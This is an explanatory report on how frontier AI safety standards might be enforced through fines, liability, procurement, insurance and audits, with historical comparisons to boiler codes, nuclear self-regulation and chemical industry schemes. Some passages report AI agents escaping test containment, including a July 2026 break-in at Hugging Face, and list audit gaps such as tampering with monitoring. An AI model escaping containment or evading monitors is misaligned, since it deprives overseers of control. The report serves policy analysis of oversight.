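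The comparison also counts all lost revenue as lost profit. Alder would save some computing costs by serving fewer customers. If those savings came to half the lost revenue, the delay would cost only €42 million, and the original fine would be enough. But customers who leave during the delay may never come back, so the delay could cost more than a single month's losses.

An order to withdraw the model could cost much more than a fine. Suppose Alder earns a fifth of its revenue, or €4 billion a year, in the EU, and that skipping the tests brings a 5% chance of losing all of that revenue for three months. The loss would be €1 billion, so the expected cost is €50 million. Together with the fine, this brings the expected cost of skipping the tests to €110 million, so Alder does better to test.

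Liability to victims can have the same effect. Suppose an accident would cause €5 billion of damage, and the tests would reduce its probability from 2% to 1%. If there is a 60% chance that courts would make Alder pay for the damage, skipping the tests adds €30 million to its expected costs.

| What Alder risks by skipping the tests | Expected cost of skipping | Cheaper choice, if the delay costs €83 million |
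|---|---|---|
| Fine only | €60 million | Skip |
| Fine and extra liability | €90 million | Test |
| Fine and withdrawal from the EU market | €110 million | Test |
| All three | €140 million | Test |

The probabilities are invented, and changing them could change the result. Withdrawal is also a strong threat only if Alder has nothing else to sell. If European customers went back to its previous model and Alder kept 80% of its EU revenue, the expected cost of withdrawal would fall from €50 million to €10 million. The total expected cost of the fine and withdrawal would then be €70 million, and Alder would skip the tests again.

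Regulators may also hesitate to order a model's withdrawal, which is their strongest power. Hospitals, banks and public offices that have built services on the model would suffer and complain to their governments. A company that expects the Commission to back down will estimate the chance of withdrawal at well below 5%.

### How a standard enters a negligence case

Courts can push companies to comply even without an AI statute. In California, as in most places with a similar legal tradition, people and companies must pay for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. A victim who sues for negligence has to show what a careful company would have done, and a recognised standard is useful evidence of that. If the standard requires a monitor on every test and Alder ran a test without one, the victim's lawyer can show the jury that requirement.

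A company can use the same evidence to defend itself. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, argued to the state senate in 2025 that if an independent body wrote meaningful standards, a company could tell the court it had fulfilled its duty of care by meeting them. They said courts could already weigh such evidence and no new law was necessary.

A company can be held liable even if it followed its industry's usual practice. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the storm warnings. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time, but the appeal court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. An AI company that meets an outdated standard when a cheap and much better test exists could be held liable for the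 same reason. This risk gives companies some incentive to do more than the standard requires, which a certificate alone does not.

The weakness of negligence law is that rulings come late and are hard to predict. Dean Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that most injury claims end in dismissal or settlement, so few produce a ruling that other companies can learn from. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money, even if someone else may be more at fault. Ball estimates from earlier studies that only about half the money paid out reaches the victims.

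Another problem is that a company can't pay more than it has. If Alder could raise at most €50 billion and its model could cause €200 billion of damage, Alder would leave the other €150 billion out of its calculations. Liability is therefore weakest against the catastrophes that many advocates of AI standards worry about most.

### Trading oversight for protection from lawsuits

Ball, a policy researcher, proposes letting developers exchange some of this uncertainty for private oversight. Under his plan, a legislature would create a commission to license private bodies that write safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its standards and submit to an annual audit. In return, a safe harbour would protect it from liability in tort (the law of wrongful injury) when other people misuse its models.

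Ball's main argument is an analogy with other basic technologies. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, because telephones have too many uses for the company to answer for all of them. A power company can be liable when its badly maintained lines start a fire, but not when a customer misuses the electricity. Ball thinks AI is an even clearer case. Courts usually ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and a developer of general intelligence could foresee almost anything that people do with it.

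Ball's safe harbour would not protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would not affect civil rights or consumer protection laws. A developer would also remain liable for its own use of a model. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the agents were running in OpenAI's own evaluation, so the safe harbour would not have protected OpenAI. This limit is an advantage of the design because it keeps developers liable for much of the research that customers never see.

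A safe harbour would give Alder a stronger incentive to test. Even after full testing, Alder faces a 1% chance of the €5 billion accident and, if it happens, a 60% chance of paying for it, which is an expected cost of €30 million. The safe harbour would remove that cost if the accident came from a customer's misuse. Testing would then save Alder about €37 million, instead of €7 million, compared with skipping the tests and facing both the fine and the liability.

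But under the safe harbour, the victims would bear the €30 million. Alder would also have less reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose an additional filter costs €4 million and halves the remaining chance of the accident. Without the safe harbour, the filter is well worth buying because it saves Alder €15 million in expected liability, but under the safe harbour it saves Alder nothing.

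Ball considers a weaker version that would keep some of this incentive. Courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but victims could rebut this with evidence. If they then won 20% of the time instead of 60%, the filter would still save Alder €5 million, enough to justify its price. Ball concedes that some companies might not join on these terms. He also suggests limiting full protection to smaller accidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

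Companies might also look for the most lenient overseer. To guard against this, Ball proposes that if the government revokes an overseer's licence, every developer it has certified loses protection. Alder would then have reason to avoid an overseer known for ignoring Birch's failures. The rule could be hard to use if one overseer had certified most of the industry. Revoking its licence would expose careful companies to lawsuits along with the careless one, so officials might be reluctant to do it.

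### What California enacted

California considered a version of this exchange but enacted a much weaker law. The bill, SB 813, changed so much between 2025 and 2026 that descriptions of its early drafts are inaccurate for the final law.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that under the bill's first version, from March 2025, private organisations chosen by the state's Attorney General would have certified AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless the defendant had acted intentionally. It would have protected both the developer and businesses that used the certified product, which went further than Ball's proposal.

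The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the draft, the pedestrian's family could not have sued either the company or the developer. The analysis also warns that competing certifiers would have a motive to lower their standards. Fathom, the bill's sponsor and one of the institutes where Ball worked, said it was one of the few organisations likely to qualify as a certifier.

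Industry groups opposed the draft as well, although it offered them protection. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" had no objective criteria. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted the state to build on ISO's work instead of creating new bodies.

The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care that victims could rebut. According to a California Assembly committee, a later draft would have created a state commission to write a minimum set of standards based on existing law and an advanced set for systems that did substantially better. The two sets resembled Brundage's proposal for more than one standard.

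The final text of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), dropped the immunity, the presumption of due care and the standards commission. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system by January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify suitable standards. No company has to hire one of these auditors, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

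The remaining legal incentive is a single sentence about lawsuits. If an AI system causes harm, an audit of it under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury can hear about the audit and still decide that the company was careless. The Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do roughly this, so the law may do less to protect developers than to increase the supply of auditors whose work a court would take seriously.

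Even that incentive has a drawback for a cautious company. An auditor may find a serious fault, and if the company doesn't fix it in time, a victim's lawyer could try to use the findings to show that managers knew. A company that never commissioned an audit would have no such document. The problem could shrink if juries came to treat the absence of an audit as a sign of carelessness, but nothing in the law's text requires them to.

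### Buyers

Customers can enforce a standard more simply than courts can, by refusing to buy from companies that don't meet it. The Judiciary Committee's analysis suggested that certification might not need to offer immunity, because the trust of businesses, consumers and government procurement officers could be enough of a reward. Ball similarly thinks a government-backed certificate might be worth far more to frontier developers than an ordinary fine would cost them, because they hope to sell to banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses.

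Losing a contract under a procurement rule is also more certain than being fined. Suppose a government offers a contract worth €200 million a year, and only companies with a certificate may bid. If Alder would otherwise win the contract, it loses the full €200 million by skipping the tests, more than twice the cost of the delay. Nobody has to catch Alder or prove anything in court, because it has to produce the certificate before it can bid.

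In July 2025 President Trump used the US government's purchasing power over AI by ordering federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. These are not safety standards, but a similar contract term could require a developer to contain its agents during tests.

Requiring suppliers to meet a standard can delay government purchases and make them more expensive, which is why governments hesitate to do it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 892, which would have created a procurement standard for automated decision systems and barred state agencies from buying such systems until the standard was ready. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because he expected delays and higher costs for important projects. His worry was reasonable, given how late the European standards have been. A government could avoid the problem by phasing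 in the requirement after the standard is published, but its agencies would be buying uncertified systems in the meantime.

### Insurers and investors

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has an interest in preventing them. It can charge careful companies less, refuse to cover careless ones, or inspect its customers, as insurers of nuclear power stations do. A standard makes companies cheaper to assess, because the insurer can ask for one certificate instead of investigating each company from scratch. If meeting a standard cut Alder's premium from €100 million to €60 million, the saving would cover nearly half the cost of the month's delay.

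To offer that discount, the insurer needs to know how much the standard reduces the risk. Fire insurers can draw on records of many thousands of fires, but nobody has comparable records of accidents with frontier AI. When insurers can't estimate a risk, they may withdraw cover instead of encouraging safety. Ball says this happened in the United States in the 1980s, when uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, aircraft makers, doctors and day-care centres struggling to find affordable cover.

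Some insurers are preparing to withdraw from AI risks too. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, is instead combining insurance with audits against AIUC-1, a standard it has published for AI agents. This is close to the mechanism that advocates of standards describe, but it covers the agents that businesses sell and use, so it gives frontier developers little reason to change how they train models they haven't released.

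Investors could also set conditions. A lender might require Alder to keep a certificate for as long as the loan lasts, or a pension fund might refuse to buy shares without one. Anthropic warns investors about unpredictable legal claims in its share prospectus, but this creates weaker pressure because disclosing a risk doesn't oblige the company to reduce it. The pressure would be greater if the company also told investors that it met a named standard, because they could sue if the statement was false.

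Shareholders may not want more caution. They lose money when an accident damages the company, but they bear only part of the harm to everyone else, and they profit when the company launches before its competitors. An investor who owned shares in two competing companies would have more reason to support a common standard, since she would gain nothing when one took customers from the other and could lose on both if an accident turned the public against the industry.

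## When have standards bodies changed an industry's behaviour?

American boiler makers and nuclear power companies changed how they worked after engineers and inspectors began to hold them to written standards. American chemical companies adopted a scheme with similar aims, but researchers found no sign that it reduced their pollution. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, seems to have had a modest effect on the facilities that follow it. The differences between these cases suggest what a standards body needs to succeed, and how much of that already exists for frontier AI.

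### Boilers

A steam boiler can burst if its metal is weak or its operator lets the pressure rise too high. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015), a short account by a pipe contractor, reports over 2,000 boiler explosions in the United States between 1880 and 1890. Inspections were random, there were no operating guidelines, and operators regularly turned up the pressure.

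In March 1905 an old boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people, according to *140 Years and Counting*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Massachusetts set up a five-man board, which published rules for boilers in 1908.

Other states then wrote their own codes, and a boiler had to meet the requirements of each state where it was used. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Century Jurisdiction* describes this as difficult and expensive for manufacturers. In *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, Brennan quotes someone who had seen a boiler with twenty-two stamps, one for each state standard, and almost no room for more.

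ASME formed a committee in 1911 to write a common boiler code. Its volunteers included manufacturers and users, and they published the first edition in 1914–15. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* recounts how some manufacturers opposed limits on steam pressure and several railroad managers wanted different inspection rules. One Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business accused the society of underhanded dealings. Most states nevertheless wrote the code into law over the following years.

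The code also benefited manufacturers, who could now sell one design in many states. Boiler makers in the West had feared that eastern companies would dominate the market. Instead, California's largest manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after the state adopted the code than in the previous ten, and 30% more cheaply. One company's record can't prove that the code caused the growth, but compliance plainly didn't ruin the company. AI companies gain less from a shared safety standard, since their models already work anywhere. But if California, New York and Illinois each demanded a different audit, AI companies would have a similar reason to want one standard that satisfied all three.

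It is much harder to say how many explosions the code prevented. Ahern's figure isn't adjusted for the number of boilers in use, and it ends more than twenty years before the code appeared. ASME says the code has contributed significantly to public safety, but ASME wrote the code. Any fall in explosions in later decades would partly reflect better steel and the spread of electric motors in factories. The effect on manufacturers' conduct is clearer, because they could not legally sell boilers that didn't meet the code in states that had made it law.

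### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants and press them to improve. No law required this. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes the decision to a recognition that any one utility's actions affect all the others. The utilities had money as well as reputation at stake. Under the Price-Anderson Act, plant owners share the cost of compensating victims of a major accident. The commentator Jack Devanney describes them as, in effect, one another's insurers.

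The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) develops its performance criteria with the industry but has the final say over them. Its experienced staff and people from other plants then examine how each plant operates. According to slides published by the think tank CSIS, the reports are confidential and a plant's rating affects its insurance. If a plant fails to improve, INPO takes the matter as high as the company's board, and the pressure can lead to new leadership or a shutdown. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

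Much of the pressure comes from other chief executives. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), an executive at the power company NRG Energy describes how they challenge one another about what they have done, what resulted and how they will improve. A chief executive might ignore an inspector's critical letter, but explaining a poor rating to a room of peers who run better plants is more embarrassing.

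INPO took time to acquire this authority. Some members challenged it during its first five years, and a review by senior executives strengthened it.

INPO also had a regulator, the NRC, behind it. INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown, according to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They quote Joseph Rees, the leading historian of INPO, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A utility that resisted INPO knew it might have to deal with the NRC instead.

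Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. This is a historical judgement that would be difficult to test statistically. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, explains that nearly all the companies in a concentrated industry tend to join such a scheme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, so INPO can't be given all the credit for what followed.

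The arrangement also did not catch every danger. In the autumn of 2001, NRC inspectors were worried enough about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to prepare an emergency order to shut it down. Senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to an inspector general's report described in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. The following February, when INPO had been inspecting American plants for two decades, workers found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel.

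Success can also make the regulator look unnecessary. In 2017 the nuclear industry proposed replacing the NRC's engineering inspections with self-assessments, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* (2017). An NRC working group had suggested a much smaller change that would have cut inspection hours by 8% to 15%. The two organisations still work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the latest American report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

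### Responsible Care

Chemical companies also feared being blamed for one another's accidents. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls later showed that only Americans who lived near a plant distinguished between chemical companies. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash compared such codes and found that trade associations tend to impose them only where citizens and governments see an industry as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

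Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes listed what companies had to manage but let them choose their own targets. For instance, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but didn't specify how much. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association with its chief executive's signature.

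No outsider had to check these assessments, and by the time King and Lenox wrote, the association had expelled no members for failing to meet the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was not entirely free to be tougher, because competition law often limits how far companies can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

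Members of a scheme are hard to compare fairly with non-members because companies choose whether to join, a problem known as self-selection. Clean companies may join to advertise their record, which makes the scheme look more effective than it is, while dirty companies may join to improve their image, which has the opposite effect.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Federal law requires these facilities to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and rated it a good performer if it emitted less than predicted and a poor one if it emitted more.

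Members of Responsible Care were larger and better known than non-members, and polluted more than expected for their size and sector. After 1990 their relative performance improved more slowly. When King and Lenox used a method that removes fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that method can estimate the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left, and membership grew only from 130 companies to 160. The results therefore provide no evidence that the programme helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

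The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. But after 1990, companies outside its Responsible Care programme began to improve faster, while members continued at their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies that hadn't joined.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tackled self-selection more directly. They used circumstances at a company's other plants, which would affect whether the company joined but not how much a particular plant polluted. For example, if local rules force a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, membership costs the company less because it already has to do some of the work, so it is more likely to join. Its Louisiana plant then becomes part of the programme, although the New Jersey rules don't apply there. If membership reduces pollution, pollution from the Louisiana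 plant should fall.

Their data covered 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership did not reduce a plant's pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7% to 9%, which is more than the average plant's yearly reduction. The results would be unreliable if companies carried cleaner technology from one plant to another, because New Jersey's rules would then affect plants in Louisiana too. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested for this statistically, but such tests can't rule it out.

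The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports better results. Its members are three times safer than other chemical companies, according to an article by 3E, which credits Responsible Care. Both accounts could be true, because the industry's figure concerns safety while the studies concern pollution, and the programme has required outside certification since 2002, after the period the studies cover. But a simple comparison of members with non-members can't show whether the programme made companies safer or safer companies were more likely to join.

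### ISO 14001

ISO introduced ISO 14001 in 1996. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it is a process standard. A facility has to review its environmental practices, make a plan, assign responsibilities and be ready to correct problems, but it doesn't have to prove that it pollutes less or breaks fewer laws. Companies may declare their own compliance, though ISO strongly encourages them to hire an outside certifier, who then returns each year. The system and its first audit can cost a facility from $25,000 to over $100,000.

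*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, by Potoski and Prakash, covers 3,709 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, of which 151 had a certificate by December 2001. In 2000 and 2001, certified facilities were in breach of air pollution rules 11.4% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for the others, a difference of about four days a year.

They then adjusted for self-selection. One model predicted which facilities would seek certification, based on their compliance history, their size, how often inspectors visited and other characteristics. A second model estimated the effect of certification after allowing for that prediction. This time certification reduced the time in breach by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

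Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment. If certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and certification had lowered that by 7 percentage points, they would have been in breach over 18% of the time without it, much more than the average uncertified facility. This is possible, because facilities with middling records and frequent inspections were the most likely to join, but the estimate depends on the model being right about why they joined. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 52 days a year. A facility that obtained its certificate late in 2001 counts as certified for both years.

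Potoski and Prakash reached a similar conclusion about pollution itself in *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), which studied over 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than others. Other researchers disagree about whether ISO 14001 improves environmental performance. Potoski and Prakash acknowledge that voluntary programmes in general also have a mixed record. Companies in one American government programme greatly reduced their releases of the chemicals it targeted, while electric utilities that promised to cut carbon dioxide did no better than those that made no promise.

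### Why companies join, and why they do the work

Potoski and Prakash explain these results with the theory of clubs, which the economist James Buchanan set out in 1965. A club provides something that members can share without using it up and that non-members can't have. For ISO 14001, that benefit is a good reputation with regulators, customers and neighbours. The main burden of membership is the work that the standard requires. A club has to make its reputation valuable enough for companies to join, and stop members from benefiting from it without doing the work.

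The calculation resembles the one for Alder and Birch, except that the penalty is the loss of the certificate. Suppose a certificate is worth *B* to a facility each year, the required work costs *C*, and an auditor has probability *d* of catching a facility that skips the work. Doing the work is the better choice only if *dB*, the expected loss from skipping it, exceeds *C*. If the work costs $50,000 and auditors catch half of those who skip it, the certificate has to be worth more than $100,000.

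Under Responsible Care before 2002, *d* was close to zero, so a company had little to lose by neglecting the codes, however much it valued its membership. A better reputation for the programme would only have made it more attractive to join and do nothing. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies related dangers for any such scheme: poor performers may join to hide among better ones, and members may leave the effort to others.

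Nuclear utilities wanted every plant to join INPO, since any plant left outside could cause an accident that hurt them all. An ISO 14001 certificate, by contrast, marks a factory as better than its competitors in the eyes of customers, so it would lose much of its value if every factory had one. Frontier developers have both motives, since each would like to look safer than its competitors and all of them could suffer if one causes a disaster.

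### Six conditions

Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that companies' own commitments could restrain them, wanted many more cases like these. In 2023 he offered to pay researchers to study standards in other industries. He asked for failures as well as successes, and suggested credit ratings as a possible failure. Several dozen studies followed, on subjects ranging from aviation and biosafety to Apollo 11's precautions against hypothetical life on the moon. He published a list of them but put off writing his own reflections.

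Karnofsky's short study of farm animal welfare standards, based on a conversation with Lewis Bollard, an expert in the field, found that some standards had almost every producer on board because they described what producers already did. Others asked for more and had fewer participants. Standards also tended to stay about as strict as they began, because the people who wrote them didn't want to lose members. The number of companies that adopt an AI standard will therefore be a poor measure of its effect, and a weak first edition may be hard to strengthen.

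Together with club theory, the four main cases suggest six conditions that help a standards body succeed.

A small group of firms with a shared reputation can put strong pressure on its members. INPO had only 27 members when the NRC described it, few enough for their chief executives to know one another. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but Responsible Care shows that this may not be enough. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by improving public opinion of them without solving the problem. A standard can also spread without a small group behind it. ISO 14001 had nearly 50,000 certified facilities in about 118 countries by 2003.

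Conduct should also be measurable. An inspector can check a boiler against its code, but "ongoing reduction" of waste could mean almost anything. Researchers were able to show how little Responsible Care had achieved because they had public data on emissions, which the law required and the programme did not. INPO is a partial exception, because its inspectors judge how well people run a complicated plant. Expert judgement can evidently replace some measurement if the experts know the work and companies accept their verdict.

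The case for independent inspection rests partly on the contrast between ISO 14001 and Responsible Care. Both told companies how to manage environmental risk, but only ISO 14001 had regular outside audits during the years that researchers studied. Potoski and Prakash conjecture that the audits discouraged members from shirking. The comparison is limited because their main study measured legal compliance, while the studies of Responsible Care measured pollution. INPO's inspections are not fully independent, since the nuclear industry pays for INPO and lends it inspectors. King and Lenox recommend "informed outsiders", and INPO's inspectors know the industry well but are too closely tied to it to fit that description fully.

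Inspections have consequences when real sanctions back them. A manufacturer whose boiler failed the code lost its customers in states that had adopted the code, and a badly run nuclear plant could lose its managers or its permission to operate. Responsible Care, by contrast, expelled no one. ISO 14001 is harder to explain, because it appears to have worked even though Potoski and Prakash found no clear mechanism for punishing members that broke its rules. The prospect of failing the next annual audit may have been enough for a standard that required good management but no particular result.

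Companies also need to believe that a government will act if they don't. The NRC backed INPO, and state law backed the boiler code. But chemical companies also feared new regulation, which was one reason they created Responsible Care. A threat of regulation works badly if companies can remove it just by setting up a scheme. INPO's members still faced a regulator after they set up INPO, and it could act when an individual plant failed. Even then, officials may hesitate to use their power, as they did at Davis-Besse.

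Finally, buyers or insurers have to care whether companies comply. Insurance strengthened INPO, and Ford required its suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certificates. Consumers mattered less. Of three managers of certified plants whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed, only one described the certificate as a signal to consumers. Buyers can do harm if they reward a label without checking how the companies behave. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because membership makes careful and careless companies look alike.

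Four cases are too few to show how much each of the six conditions contributes, but the evidence is strongest for outside inspection combined with a sanction. The boiler code and INPO had both, while Responsible Care had neither. Shared reputation, which advocates of self-regulation often stress, seems better at getting companies to join a scheme than at changing their behaviour.

### How frontier AI scores

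By December 2026 frontier AI met several of these conditions in part and none of them fully.

| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms with a shared reputation | Partly | Six companies signed the White House Accord, few enough for their chief executives to press one another. But they compete fiercely, and other developers never signed. |
| Measurable conduct | Partly | An auditor could check containment, records and incident reports today. Experts have no agreed limit for dangerous capability. |
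| Independent inspection | Not yet | The Accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, but each company largely decides what its controls should achieve. Illinois will require audits from 2028. |
| A real sanction | Partly | The European Commission can fine a developer or order a model off the market. California's fines are small for a large developer, and the Accord has no announced penalty. |
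| A credible threat of regulation | Partly | The EU and some American states already have laws. Congress has passed none of the proposals for frontier AI, and the federal government has mostly preferred voluntary measures. |
| Buyers or insurers who care | Barely | Insurers have no long record of accidents from which to set prices, and some are excluding AI. Customers can't see how a company conducts its research. |

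Like the early form of Responsible Care, the Accord lets signatories set most of their own targets and states no penalty for failure. Its promise of external auditors is an important improvement, because Responsible Care had none for over a decade. But the chemical companies' emissions were public. If the AI auditors report only to the companies that hire them, outsiders won't be able to check the companies' performance as King and Lenox did.

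An AI version of INPO would also need companies to let experienced people from rival laboratories examine their work, hear the results in front of other chief executives, and accept that the inspectors could take a serious failure to a regulator. The European Commission already has some of the powers such a regulator would need, but no federal body in the United States has comparable authority.

### Where the comparison breaks down

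INPO is the most attractive model for advocates of AI standards, but it developed in an industry with unusually little competition. King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced economic competition between nuclear utilities. A plant manager in Ohio could explain a safety improvement to a colleague in Texas with little risk of losing customers. An engineer who explained how her AI company contains its agents might also reveal how it trains them, which could help a competitor overtake it. Each visit by inspectors borrowed from rival laboratories would raise the same worry.

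AI may also do serious harm before it has an accident record. Thousands of boilers had exploded before engineers wrote a common code. The nuclear industry founded INPO after Three Mile Island, and the chemical industry adopted Responsible Care after Bhopal. These disasters showed what could go wrong and made companies willing to accept rules they had previously avoided. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 caused alarm but did far less harm than Bhopal. If the first AI disaster is too severe for the industry to recover from, a standard written in response will come too late.

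Near-misses can supply some of the missing evidence. At Davis-Besse, workers found the hole before the vessel leaked, and engineers could learn from it without anyone being hurt. AI companies could study agents' escapes in the same way if they reported them honestly and in a common format. But people mostly learn from near-misses about kinds of danger they have already noticed. A thousand reports of agents reaching forbidden websites might reveal very little about how a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

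The last difference is that AI changes faster. ASME's committee took about four years to produce its first code, and boilers worked much the same way throughout. A set of tests for frontier models can become outdated in a fraction of that time. Nuclear inspectors can also return to the same reactor to check whether its managers have fixed last year's fault, whereas a frontier developer may have replaced a model before an inspector finishes reporting on it.

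INPO's method adapts to change better than the boiler code does. Its inspectors press for excellence in how people run a plant, so they can raise their expectations without waiting for a new rulebook. An AI standards body could copy this by spending less on writing standards and more on inspectors who have built frontier models and can visit laboratories often. It would then depend heavily on those inspectors' judgement, and if it also copied INPO's confidentiality, the public could not check whether they were too lenient.

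## How can outsiders tell whether a standard is being met?

Outsiders can rarely watch a frontier developer at work, so they depend on what the company publishes, what they can test for themselves, what an auditor finds in its records, and what the company or its staff report when something goes wrong. Each kind of evidence misses things that another can reveal. For example, suppose Alder claims to meet the sample cyber standard's requirement that agents under test can't leave their network.

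### What each kind of evidence can show

Alder's own report is the easiest evidence to get. It puts the claim on record, so people can check it against what they learn later, but it can't show that the claim is true. Companies also tend to leave out what readers need to judge it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers' reports on their models often omit the methods of outside tests and sometimes don't name the testers. Publishing more would solve only part of the problem, because some secrecy is reasonable. A full account of how a model might help with a biological attack could also help an attacker.

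Outside testers can check some claims directly. If a researcher gets Alder's released model to write working attack code, she has disproved any claim that it always refuses. A hundred failed attempts prove much less, since a more skilled attacker might succeed. She also can't find out by testing the product whether the network inside Alder's laboratory is closed. Testers with early access can do more. The British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users.

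Incident reports cover events inside the laboratory. If Alder reports that an agent reached an unapproved address, its network wasn't closed. The number of reports is harder to interpret. Suppose agents at Alder escape 50 times in a year, and Alder notices and reports 40 of the escapes. Agents at Birch escape 100 times, but Birch notices and reports only ten. Birch has twice as many escapes as Alder but reports a quarter as many. A regulator who ranked companies by the number of reports would reward Birch, even though its alarms are worse. Planting violations without warning helps show how many the alarms miss.

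Employees can reveal what a company hides. An engineer may know that a manager switched off an alarm during a training run and deleted the record. But she sees only part of the company and may misunderstand what she sees, so her report mainly helps an inspector decide where to look. A lack of reports is weak evidence that the company is meeting the standard, especially where staff fear losing their jobs.

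An auditor with access to internal records can combine these sources by comparing Alder's public claim with its network logs, planting a violation, and asking engineers in private whether the alarms stay on. What she can conclude depends on the access Alder gives her.

### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines such an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". If Alder says its model had ten attempts at each intrusion exercise, the auditor checks whether it did and whether ten were enough. An auditor who only verified claims might confirm that a company had described its practices accurately without finding that they were inadequate.

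Audits differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible when? (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment | Already |
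| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; records of computing use; staff from across the company | Problems in anything she didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
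| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; checks on the computer hardware; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1 the auditor still trusts much of what the company says. She might read Alder's policy on network access and ask a manager about it. At level 2 she would read samples of the logs, repeat some of Alder's own tests, and check that the model she examined is the one customers use. A buyer who hears only that Alder "passed an audit" can't tell which level of audit it was, so Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its level.

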